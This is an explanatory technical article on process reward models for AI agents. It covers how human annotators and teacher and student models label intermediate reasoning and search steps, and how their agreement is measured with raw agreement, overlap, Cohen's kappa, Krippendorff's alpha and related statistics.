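# Scoring intermediate reasoning steps with teacher models and human annotators, and measuring their agreement

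## Process reward models and the three kinds of scorer

A process reward model (PRM) scores the separate steps of an AI system's work, not only its final answer. The steps may be lines of a mathematical solution, calls to a software tool or queries to a search engine. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate answers and to train the system that produces them. A PRM is usually a language model itself, and it learns to score from steps that a person or a larger language model has already labelled as good or bad. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on those labels, and much of the research on PRMs concerns how to get them cheaply and whether another competent scorer would give the same ones.

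### One search, step by step

*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) gives an example of a search agent, a language model that answers questions by issuing search queries and reading the results over several rounds. The agent has to name the American actor, born on 15 February 1914, who stars in *An Annapolis Story*. It already has a candidate, Kevin McCarthy, and needs only his date of birth. It searches for "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy" and gets the biography of another Kevin McCarthy, a politician born in 1965. The dates do not match, so the agent reports that it found no answer. When the query includes the word "actor", the search returns the right man's date of birth, and the agent answers correctly.

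A trajectory is the agent's whole run, from the question to the final answer. A step is one scored unit of the trajectory, in this case a query and its results. The policy is the model that produces the trajectory. In each round, it takes in the question and everything that has happened since, and generates the next thought and query or, at the end, the answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so the failed run gets 0 and the successful one gets 1. A process reward is given for each step, so the query without "actor" gets its own 0, whatever happens afterwards.

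The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that most projects cut the text at line breaks or other fixed markers, which suits algebra better than code, where one line may make no sense without the lines around it. Search is easier to divide, since each query and its results form a natural unit, but its steps are harder to score. A line of algebra is right or wrong, whereas a query can only be useful or redundant, precise or vague, so the scorer needs a rubric, a set of written criteria for what earns a good label.

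### What a score on the final answer misses

When a question has a known answer, a program can check the result quickly, so outcome rewards leave little room for dispute. They are standard in reinforcement learning, where a policy produces trajectories, each trajectory receives a reward, and training makes higher-reward behaviour more likely. However, a single reward for a long piece of work doesn't show which parts earned it, a difficulty researchers call credit assignment.

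This gets harder as the work gets longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on the problem and puts a typical agent's run at 10 to more than 100 rounds, often with 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The whole run then receives a single score. Zhang grants that a single score works reasonably well for a short solution to a mathematics problem.

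Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several trajectories for the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the McCarthy question and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt scores 0.75 above average and each failure scores 0.25 below. (The usual version then divides by the spread of the group's rewards.) Every token in a failed attempt gets the same −0.25, including those expressing the sound idea that the actor was Kevin McCarthy. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from them, which is what researchers mean when they call outcome rewards sparse.

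Good steps in a failed attempt thus get the same penalty as bad ones. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call in the third round is penalized the same as the dozens of correct actions after it. Likewise, a bad step in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the good ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds both faults even in training methods that grade by a detailed rubric, because those methods add up the rubric's items into one number for the whole trajectory.

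*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of how a flawed step can earn full credit. The task is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculates that he uses six masks a day, but then states that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and answers 12. That answer is correct, so a program that checks only final answers would not detect the false statement.

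### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues chose that example because it was bad, but they also measured how often correct answers come with wrong steps. At DeepMind, they ran the first systematic comparison of outcome and process feedback, using grade-school word problems. One policy learned from final answers alone. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it was trained to reproduce full solutions written by people. The two policies got similar shares of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. But among problems with a correct final answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained policy's solutions, compared with 11.4% of the other's.

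Those percentages are averages over raters who often disagreed. For the outcome-trained policy, the figure is 7.9% if both raters must object to a step and 31.7% if one objection is enough. The direction of the difference is believable, but its size is much less certain.

In the same experiments, a reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps and with outcome labels on only 77%, even though it had learned from the latter. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer. They also warn against expecting the same result in other domains, because in arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. The warning seems to apply to search, where a language model may already know the answer and give it correctly after a useless query.

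Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) extended the comparison to harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human step labels, released them as the dataset PRM800K, and tested the resulting PRM by best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them all, and only the highest-scoring one counts. This requires a single score per solution, so they multiplied together the PRM's estimates that each step was correct. One doubtful step can therefore give a whole solution a low score. A solution with three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.16 and loses to one with three steps at 0.8, which gets about 0.51.

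On questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. But the two reward models had been trained on different data, so the gap could not be attributed to the kind of label alone, and a fair rerun with human labels would have cost too much. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large PRM in place of human annotators to label solutions for training much smaller models. The models trained on step labels did better at every quantity of data, even when the outcome labels came from the same large PRM, so the advantage was not merely due to the large PRM knowing more than an answer key does. The experiment also suggested that the DeepMind comparison had found so little difference in final answers because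 a small amount of step labelling does about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, and the advantage appears as the number of step labels grows.

### What the scores are for

Best-of-N does not change the policy, while the other uses of step scores train it. Before supervised fine-tuning, developers can remove trajectories that contain low-scoring steps, including those that reached the right answer by chance. Preference optimisation trains on pairs of trajectories and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Step scores let developers rank two trajectories that both succeeded or both failed. In reinforcement learning, step scores supplement or replace the outcome reward, so a good query in a failed search can still be rewarded. Wen and colleagues trained a single search agent with filtered fine-tuning, preference pairs and reinforcement learning in turn.

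A scorer good enough for one of these purposes may not be good enough for another. Zheng and colleagues note that a PRM with high accuracy on a fixed test set can still guide a search or a training run badly, because the policy starts making kinds of mistakes that the PRM's training examples never covered. Process rewards are also not yet the default for agents. According to *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the prevailing methods either fine-tune on successful trajectories or apply reinforcement learning to outcomes, and typically supervise only the trajectory as a whole.

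### Human, teacher and student

A human scorer reads each step and labels it using the rubric. A teacher is a strong language model that is given the rubric in its prompt and produces labels in bulk. A student is a smaller model that learns to reproduce the teacher's labels and then scores steps on its own.

Projects use all three kinds of scorer mainly because human labelling takes so much work. Solutions in two standard test sets for PRMs average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, as Zheng and colleagues note, so labelling every step takes several times as much work as labelling only the answers. Training multiplies the work again. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 questions, with five searches per attempt. That comes to 400,000 steps, half as many as in PRM800K. The next training run produces another 400,000, which is too many for people to score during training.

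Human annotators are limited by ability as well as by money and time. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe that once tasks approach expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. Zheng and colleagues write that, as problems get harder, checking the steps becomes "exponentially harder" than generating the answer. They offer no measurement for this claim, and it is probably too strong. But the worry behind it is reasonable, since an annotator who cannot follow a correct but unfamiliar step may well mark it wrong.

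A teacher model removes most of the human labour but is slow to run. Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with 3 billion. The student scored queries and rewrote the poor ones. When a more powerful teacher model did both jobs instead, the agent's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, improved by less than 1%, while the time per question rose nearly fivefold. That gain is too small to justify the slowdown in a training run that scores every step.

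Most labelling has therefore moved away from people. Zheng and colleagues divide current projects into human, automated and semi-automated labelling, and write that the field "has pivoted toward automated supervision". *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two automatic methods. In the first, a language model judges the step. In the second, called Monte Carlo estimation, a program has a policy continue from that step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer.

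People now often check labels that models produce. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) builds a PRM for agents that analyse data. One large model makes a first pass over the steps and another assigns the final scores. The researchers compared the models' labels with those of human experts before scaling up the pipeline. *PRO-Step* (2026), on agents that retrieve documents, used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size as Wen and colleagues' teacher, to label steps and trained a PRM on those labels. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, re-scored 500 samples under the same rubric. The research team then labelled 50 trajectories by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B 84% of the time.

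That is a small sample, and the people who built the system did the checking. The 84% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the steps were good. If 90% were good, a scorer that approved every step would agree with the correct labels 90% of the time.

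## Measures of agreement between scorers

Raw agreement is the share of steps to which two scorers give the same label:

raw agreement = steps with matching labels ÷ steps that both scorers labelled

Raw agreement is the share of labels that would stay the same if one scorer replaced the other. *AgentProcessBench* calls it "step accuracy" and uses it to compare a model's labels with human ones. Because step accuracy pools the steps of all trajectories, a 20-step trajectory counts ten times as much as a two-step one. Raw agreement doesn't show which way the disagreements go, or how many matches would be expected by chance.

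A confusion matrix shows the direction of disagreements between two scorers. It is a table of counts, with one scorer's labels in the rows and the other's in the columns. *PRO-Step* doesn't print one for its model audit, in which Claude Opus 4.7 re-scored steps that QwQ-32B had labelled, but its totals are enough to rebuild it. Of the 500 sampled steps, 499 had valid labels and 402 of those matched, leaving 97 disagreements. QwQ-32B labelled 274 steps good and Claude labelled 255 good. Their sum, 529, includes each disagreement once and double-counts the steps that both models called good. Subtracting the 97 disagreements leaves 432, and half of that is 216, the number of steps both models called good.

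| | Claude: good | Claude: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B: good | 216 | 58 | 274 |
| QwQ-32B: bad | 39 | 186 | 225 |
| Total | 255 | 244 | 499 |

Claude and QwQ-32B agreed on 402 of 499 steps, a raw agreement of 80.56%. Claude rejected 58 (21%) of the steps that QwQ-32B had approved and approved 39 (17%) of those that QwQ-32B had rejected. *PRO-Step* concludes that QwQ-32B has no systematic bias towards approval. That may be right, but the audit is too small to settle it. If the two models were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as 58 to 39 would occur about 7% of the time.

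With more than two labels, the matrix also shows which labels scorers confuse. *AgentProcessBench* uses three: +1 for a step that advances the task, 0 for a neutral or exploratory step, and −1 for a harmful one. It prints matrices for two models. Both give +1 too often and have the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often mark +1. A single agreement figure would not show this pattern, and an agent trained on such scores would be rewarded for searches that achieved nothing.

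### Two meanings of "overlap"

Some papers on PRMs call raw agreement "overlap", as *SmartSearch* appears to do when it compares its student, teacher and human scores. In information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, the word usually has an older and stricter meaning:

overlap = items that both assessors call relevant ÷ items that at least one of them calls relevant

Overlap, also known as intersection over union or the Jaccard index, is the number of items both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. It ignores the items that both call irrelevant, which makes sense when nearly everything in a collection is irrelevant. Suppose two assessors read 1,000 documents, and each marks 20 as relevant, with 10 in common. They give the same label to 980 documents, so raw agreement is 98%, but the overlap is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%.

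The standard reference is Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), in which three assessors judged documents for each topic in a test collection from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). *Implications of Inter-Rater Agreement on a Student Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2010) gives her results as an overlap of 0.421 to 0.494 for pairs of assessors and 0.301 for all three. The three-way overlap cannot exceed the lowest pairwise overlap, since adding a third assessor can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. The same is true of raw agreement if all three scorers must match, so a three-way figure should not be compared with a two-way one.

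Lawyers' searches for evidence still use the older measure, overlap. In a case study in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), first-level reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that a subject expert had accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers had accepted. So for every 100 documents the expert accepted, the reviewers accepted about 169, including 66 of the expert's 100. Both accepted 66 of the 203 documents that either accepted, an overlap of about 0.33. This is low, but within the range of 0.158 to 0.350 that the paper cites for pairs of professional reviewers. Even a single expert judging the same documents at different times reached only 0.602 to 0.806.

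On the *PRO-Step* audit, the older measure gives 216 ÷ 313, or 69%, for good steps, and 186 ÷ 283, or 66%, for bad ones. Raw agreement on the same labels is much higher, at 81%. Papers don't always make clear which measure they use. *Better Than Their Reputation?* (2012) says that early TREC studies used "simple percentage-agreement or overlap counts" and that later ones used Jaccard's coefficient. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes Voorhees's overlap as the number of common judgements divided by the total number of judgements, which most readers would take to mean raw agreement.

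Voorhees found that disagreement of this size mostly doesn't spoil comparisons between search engines. When Parry and colleagues repeated her experiment on a newer collection, their assessors agreed less than hers had, yet their judgements ranked the search systems in nearly the same order as the original assessors' judgements (a rank correlation of 0.897, where 1 means an identical order). This is only slightly reassuring for PRMs. A ranking averages over thousands of judgements, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Some of that happens in training too, but more data will not remove a scorer's consistent preference for one kind of query.

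### Cohen's kappa

Two scorers who label at random will still match on some steps. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds that level:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two scorers would reach if each assigned labels at random while keeping the same label frequencies. It is calculated by multiplying the two scorers' frequencies for each label and adding the products. In the *PRO-Step* audit, QwQ-32B labelled 54.9% of steps good and Claude 51.1%, so by chance both would label 28.1% of steps good and 22.0% bad (45.1% × 48.9%). Chance agreement is therefore 50.1%, and kappa is (0.806 − 0.501) ÷ (1 − 0.501) = 0.61, which means the models' agreement was 61% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative kappa means agreement worse than chance.

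That average hides large differences between kinds of step:

| Step type | Steps in audit | Share of training data | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 28.3% | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 71.2% | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 0.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 |

Final answers make up 40% of the audit but only 28% of the training data, and they raise the average. They also already have an outcome reward. The relevant kappa for anyone who wants a PRM to score searches is 0.52.

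On reasoning steps, the two models agreed little more than they would by chance. *PRO-Step* attributes this to the subjectivity of deciding whether a thought adds something new and useful, and notes that such steps make up only a tenth of the audit. They are an even smaller part of the training data, so the low agreement does little harm there. It would matter more for an agent that does much of its work between searches. The estimate of agreement is very rough, though, because it is based on only 50 steps, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.40.

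Kappa also depends on how common good steps are, often called the base rate. Suppose two scorers label 100 steps and disagree on 20, ten in each direction. If both call half the steps good, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. If both call 80% good, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and kappa falls to about 0.38. At 90% good, chance agreement reaches 82% and kappa is slightly below zero, although raw agreement is 80% in all three cases. A scorer that approves every step gets a kappa of 0, however many steps are good.

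Statisticians have long complained that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. I would not call that a fault here, because a low kappa means that the scorers agree little more than expected by chance.

Two scorers can each reject 20% of steps but have only half of those rejections in common, which matters to a developer who wants the labels to catch bad searches. The objection that kappa depends on the balance of good and bad steps is fairer when someone compares kappas across datasets, since a higher value may only mean that the balance was more even. The *PRO-Step* audit used a stratified sample in which QwQ-32B had labelled 55% of steps good, compared with 64% in the full training data, so the kappa for the full data could differ. Publishing the whole confusion matrix avoids this problem by letting readers calculate whichever measure they need.

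Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". *PRO-Step* calls its kappa of 0.61 substantial. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.54 to 0.68, so "moderate" would be just as defensible. The scale's cutoffs also don't depend on what the labels are for.

### Graded labels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, so on a five-point scale, a 3 against a 4 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. Parry and colleagues had assessors grade relevance on four levels. Kappa between the original and new assessors was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four grades, but between 0.28 and 0.31 after the researchers merged the grades into two, so some of the disagreement had been about the degree of relevance.

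Weighted kappa keeps the grades and gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa usually penalises a disagreement by the distance between the two grades (linear weights) or the square of that distance (quadratic weights). Suppose two scorers label 100 steps as bad, neutral or good, each using those labels 30, 20 and 50 times respectively, and they disagree on 20 steps. Ordinary kappa is 0.68 regardless of which grades they disagree between. If all the disagreements are between neighbouring grades, linear weighted kappa is 0.78 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.87. If they are all between bad and good, the values are 0.57 and 0.47.

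The choice of weights can therefore change the result a lot, and a paper that reports weighted kappa without naming the weights omits important information. Both kinds of weights also assume that the grades are evenly spaced, which is doubtful for a scale like the one in *AgentProcessBench*, where a neutral step wastes a little time and a harmful one may send an email that can't be unsent.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

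alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of scorers, handles missing labels and can use different penalties for different kinds of scale, so it suits projects where several annotators each label only some of the steps. It estimates chance agreement from all the scorers' labels pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps each scorer's frequencies separate. On the *PRO-Step* table, both are 0.61 to two decimal places because QwQ-32B and Claude approved similar numbers of steps. When one scorer is much more lenient than the other, alpha is lower than kappa. Like kappa, alpha falls when one label dominates.

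### Finding the first error

In mathematics, labels on the steps after a first mistake are hard to interpret. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that finds x = 2 when x should be 3. The later algebra may be valid but use the wrong number, and two careful scorers could reasonably label it differently. The benchmark avoids this problem by requiring only the earliest wrong step, or a statement that there is none.

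First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories on which a scorer picks the same first wrong step as the human label, or agrees that there is none. Scorers often do worse on it than on step accuracy. In *AgentProcessBench*, the best model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in its thinking mode, matched 81.6% of step labels but only 65.8% of first-error labels. On one set of search questions, however, Llama-3.3-70B scored 46.3% on steps and 60.0% on first errors, possibly because it confused good steps with neutral ones, which lowers step accuracy but doesn't affect first-error accuracy.

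*ProcessBench* reports accuracy separately for flawed and flawless solutions and combines the two in an F1 score. This F1 is neither the measure of word overlap used for a search agent's answers nor the usual combination of precision and recall. It is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed × accuracy on flawless) ÷ (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on flawless)

F1, the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, stays close to the lower of the two, so a scorer can't do well by approving everything. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a PRM that passed 95.0% of the flawless solutions to competition problems but located the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of those figures is 49.5%, but the F1 is 2 × 4.0 × 95.0 ÷ 99.0, or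 7.7%. Another PRM, tested on easier problems, scored 44.0% on flawed solutions and 99.0% on flawless ones, for an F1 of 60.9%.

F1 is the same whichever of the two accuracies is low. A PRM with 99% accuracy on flawed solutions and 44% on flawless ones would also get 60.9%, but it would reject more than half of the flawless solutions instead of missing more than half of the errors. F1 also gives no credit for near misses, so a scorer that flags the fourth step when the error is in the third gets nothing for that solution.

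For search agents, stopping the labeling at the first error loses useful information. An agent that gets nothing from a vague query can write a better one, and a scorer should be able to reward that. *PRO-Step* therefore keeps the labels after an error.

### Comparing step scores with final answers

All the measures so far need a second scorer. When there isn't one, developers often check whether trajectories with high step scores tend to end in correct answers. The point-biserial correlation measures this relation between a numerical score and a yes-or-no outcome:

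r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average score of the trajectories that ended correctly, M₀ the average of those that didn't, s the standard deviation of all the scores and p the share of trajectories that ended correctly. If successful trajectories average 4.0 and failed ones 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and half the trajectories successful, r is 0.5. With the same averages and standard deviation but a tenth of the trajectories successful, r is 0.3. As with kappa, values of r from datasets with different success rates are not directly comparable.

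Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SRR-Judge*, used this measure for a student model that rates the steps of search agents from 1 to 5. Over 3,736 trajectories, the correlation with final correctness was 0.479 for the average rating and 0.495 for the rating of the last step. Ratings of first steps correlated much less. The correlation was below 0.5 for every model they tried, and they argue that some limit is inevitable because the outcome also depends on things outside the agent's reasoning, such as what the search engine returns.

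The ceiling is probably real, but a more basic difficulty is that a scorer can predict success without judging the steps well. Correctly marking down a useless query in a run that succeeded by luck lowers a scorer's correlation with success, while a scorer that gives every search the same middling rating and judges only the final answer may correlate quite well. The last step's rating predicted success slightly better than the average over all steps, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the answer.

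The student's ratings in *SRR-Judge* also correlated better with outcomes than those of its much larger teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1. Before training, however, the researchers had removed trajectories whose average teacher rating conflicted with the final result, so the student learned from labels selected to fit outcomes and was then tested on how well its own ratings fit outcomes. The test questions were new, so the higher correlation is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the student judges individual searches better than the teacher.

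### Why 300 steps count for fewer

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that steps are independent, but steps from one trajectory are not. They concern the same question, and a scorer who misunderstands it may mislabel several steps in a row. Labelling rules can increase this dependence. In *AgentProcessBench*, every step that depends on an earlier error also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If two annotators disagree about whether the second step was an error, they will probably disagree about the third and fourth as well.

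Take an audit of 300 steps with 85% raw agreement. If the steps were independent, the standard error would be √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 300), or 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be about plus or minus 4 points. Now suppose that the steps come from 100 trajectories of three steps each, and that the correlation within a trajectory is 0.3 (an assumed value, where 0 would mean that a disagreement on one step says nothing about the others). The variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

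design effect = 1 + (steps per trajectory − 1) × correlation within a trajectory

With three steps per trajectory and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The 300 steps then give as much information as about 188 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly plus or minus 5 points. With ten steps per trajectory and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.7 and the interval is nearly plus or minus 8 points.

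*PRO-Step*'s human audit found 84% agreement on 50 trajectories, or about 175 steps at the dataset's average of 3.5 steps per trajectory. If the correlation were again 0.3, the same calculation would give an interval from about 77% to 91%. The kappa intervals given earlier assume independent steps, so they may also be too narrow.

When the correlation is unknown, a researcher can estimate the uncertainty by resampling. A program draws whole trajectories at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, then recalculates the agreement. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. The method also works for kappa, alpha and F1. If several trajectories answer the same question, as in *PRO-Step*, which sampled 16 per question, the program should draw whole questions instead.

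For a fixed number of labels, it is better to take a few steps from many trajectories than many steps from a few. Extra reading offsets some of the saving, because an annotator has to read everything before a step to judge it.

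## How people label steps, and how far they agree

Researchers usually check a model's step scores against human labels, so errors in those labels limit how reliable the check can be. They typically choose trajectories, write a rubric, train and test annotators, have two of them label the same steps independently, and then settle the disagreements. Decisions at every stage affect how often annotators agree, and some raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

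### Choosing the trajectories

To get the labels that would improve their PRM the most, Lightman and colleagues mainly gave annotators solutions that the current PRM had scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have scored at least one step in each too highly. They did this in ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. In a simulation with a large PRM in place of the annotators, they estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random sampling.

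Only 13% of the solutions from these rounds reached the correct answer, although annotators approved 74% of the steps. The dataset therefore consists mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers, and agreement between people may be higher or lower on a policy's ordinary output.

*AgentProcessBench* is mainly a test for scorers, so it uses varied tasks. It takes 50 tasks from each of four existing benchmarks, chosen so that their descriptions differ as much as possible, and includes one trajectory from each of five models for every task. The resulting 1,000 trajectories, 472 of them successful, contain 8,509 steps. Two of the benchmarks, HotpotQA and GAIA, require the agent to look up information. The other two, BFCL and τ²-Bench, test tool calls and long conversations with a user. Search tasks account for half of the trajectories but only about 30% of the steps, because their trajectories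 are shorter. Any agreement figure for the whole benchmark therefore mostly describes tasks other than search.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a step. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for labelling agents' trajectories, shows a HotpotQA run in which one model coordinates two workers. The coordinator asks twice for notable American character actors and gets Charlie Chaplin, then Marlon Brando, each after four search cycles. It later finds the right man, Bill McCutcheon, and asks a worker whether he is an actor. The worker replies "yes", although its reasoning describes him as a software engineer. An annotator who labels each search cycle finds this fault, but one who labels whole exchanges sees only a sensible question and a correct reply.

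### Writing the rubric

Lightman and colleagues' annotators rated each step +1, 0 or −1. A step that was correct, reasonable and easy to verify got +1 if it made progress towards the solution and 0 if it didn't. All other steps got −1.

The documentation for *PRM800K* includes a 16-step solution for finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first step restates the goal and the second proposes prime factorisation, and the annotator gave both 0. The third step equates 200,000 with 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, so the annotator gave it −1. The annotator then rated four alternative versions of that step and left the remaining 13 steps unlabelled. The work took four minutes and 38 seconds.

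Annotators stopped at the first error because, in an earlier phase, they had spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions that made little progress. In that phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, they rated several alternatives at every step and could write their own when all were bad.

Even this simple rubric can cause confusion. In their main text, Lightman and colleagues describe 0 as the label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones. Under the labelling instructions in their appendix, a misleading step would more naturally get −1. Two annotators following different descriptions would label such a step differently even if they agreed about the mathematics.

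*LeanPRM* (2026) describes a similar conflict between datasets. It trains a verifier for mathematical proofs on labels based on the proof-checking language Lean, and the verifier marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. So when a step is true but unjustified, the verifier should flag an error earlier than the ProcessBench label. The number of early flags rose from 158 to 236 to 379 across three checkpoints from one training run. The researchers think the difference in convention explains most of their gap on ProcessBench, but they have not tested this directly.

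A rubric for agents must also cover reasonable attempts that fail. In *AgentProcessBench*, a step that fails for a reason outside the agent's control, such as a dead link, gets 0. Repeating a failed action without a real change of strategy gets −1. Annotators therefore have to decide how different a second query must be to count as a new attempt, and reasonable people will disagree about this.

### Training and testing the annotators

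Before the main phase, Lightman and colleagues gave every annotator 30 problems that researchers had already labelled, and accepted those who matched at least 75% of the labels. They then mixed 10 to 20 more of these problems into each round, removed annotators whose performance had dropped too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. For each test problem, the researchers marked every step that an annotator could reasonably reject, to allow for some difference of opinion.

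These tests measure how well annotators agree with the researchers, not how well they agree with each other on ordinary problems. They detect carelessness and misunderstanding, but not the researchers' own misreadings of the rubric, because all the annotators learn those misreadings in training.

The team collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000 after removing quality-control labels and labels from tasks that annotators could not complete. Annotators could give up when a problem took too long or the instructions were unclear, so the final dataset probably underrepresents the steps that people find hardest to judge.

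*AgentProcessBench* required annotators to have at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and then to take a tutorial and a proficiency test. Members of such a narrow group may agree with each other more than members of a broader one would.

### Labelling twice and settling disputes

Two experts independently labelled each trajectory in *AgentProcessBench*. They gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, which implies chance agreement of about 53%. Only about 5% of the final labels are neutral, so the experts could have disagreed about most of the neutral steps without lowering overall agreement much. These figures therefore mainly measure how well the experts could tell good steps from bad ones.

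The experts then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead had at least three experts compare each pair of research reports and used the majority choice as the label. Discussion can correct an oversight that a vote would preserve, but it can also favour whoever argues more confidently. A vote needs a third reader, but the vote counts show which cases were close. Projects that use discussion can also record disagreements by publishing the two original labels with the final one.

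*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Each task consists of a series of subgoals. For each step, annotators record which subgoal it targets, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress on it and whether the step completes it. At first, reviewers commented on an annotator's finished work, but a single task took between 5 and 20 hours to label, and reviewers struggled to give complete feedback. Reviewers now label the whole task before seeing the annotator's labels, and the software then highlights the differences. The project also banned the use of language models during annotation.

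Kappa between annotator and reviewer was 0.987 for the targeted subgoal, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility. Wang and colleagues suspect that progress and feasibility are more subjective. For example, a menu option can seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and a code change that adds both a feature and a bug may or may not count as progress.

All four kappas are higher than the one in *AgentProcessBench*, but the questions are narrower. Three have yes-or-no answers, and identifying the subgoal takes little judgment. The comparison is fully independent only if it uses the labels annotators gave before the reviewer's feedback, which is implied but not stated in the main text.

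Correcting existing labels is quicker than labelling twice. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers inspected 450 labels that an automatic method had given to reasoning steps, and changed 46, or about 10%. Annotators labelling the same steps independently might have disagreed with more of the labels, because a person who sees a doubtful label may let it stand.

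### Anchoring

The same concern applies to *AgentProcessBench*. In pilot studies, annotators found tasks such as those in GAIA and τ²-Bench ambiguous, so the researchers gave them the official solutions, along with labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They told annotators to verify every step themselves, but seeing the models' labels first may still have pulled the annotators' judgements towards those labels, an effect known as anchoring. If both annotators lean towards the same suggestions, their agreement rises, and the benchmark starts to favour the kind of model it is supposed to test.

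The researchers offer two pieces of evidence that there is no serious problem. The first is that the final labels match each of the three models' labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, which they take as a sign that annotators judged independently. This is weak evidence, because the models also disagree with one another. If one model disagreed with the other two on 90% of steps, and each model was the odd one out equally often, an annotator who always copied the majority would match each model on 70% of steps.

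The second is a direct test, in which a separate group relabelled 100 randomly chosen trajectories without seeing the models' labels. They matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. The researchers compare this with the 89.1% agreement in the main study and conclude that the models' labels probably made the work easier without introducing much systematic bias.

The 89.1% and 84.06% figures are not directly comparable, because the first compares two people's initial labels and the second compares new labels with ones the original annotators had settled by discussion. A fair baseline would be how often a third annotator who saw the models' labels matched the final labels. Suppose this person agreed with each original annotator as often as those two agreed with each other, and every discussion ended with one of the two disputed labels. If the discussions chose between those labels at random,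 the third annotator would match the final labels on 89.1% of steps. If they always settled on the third annotator's label, the figure could be as high as 94.6%. Under these assumptions, the group without references fell short of a fair baseline by at least 5 points and perhaps by 10.

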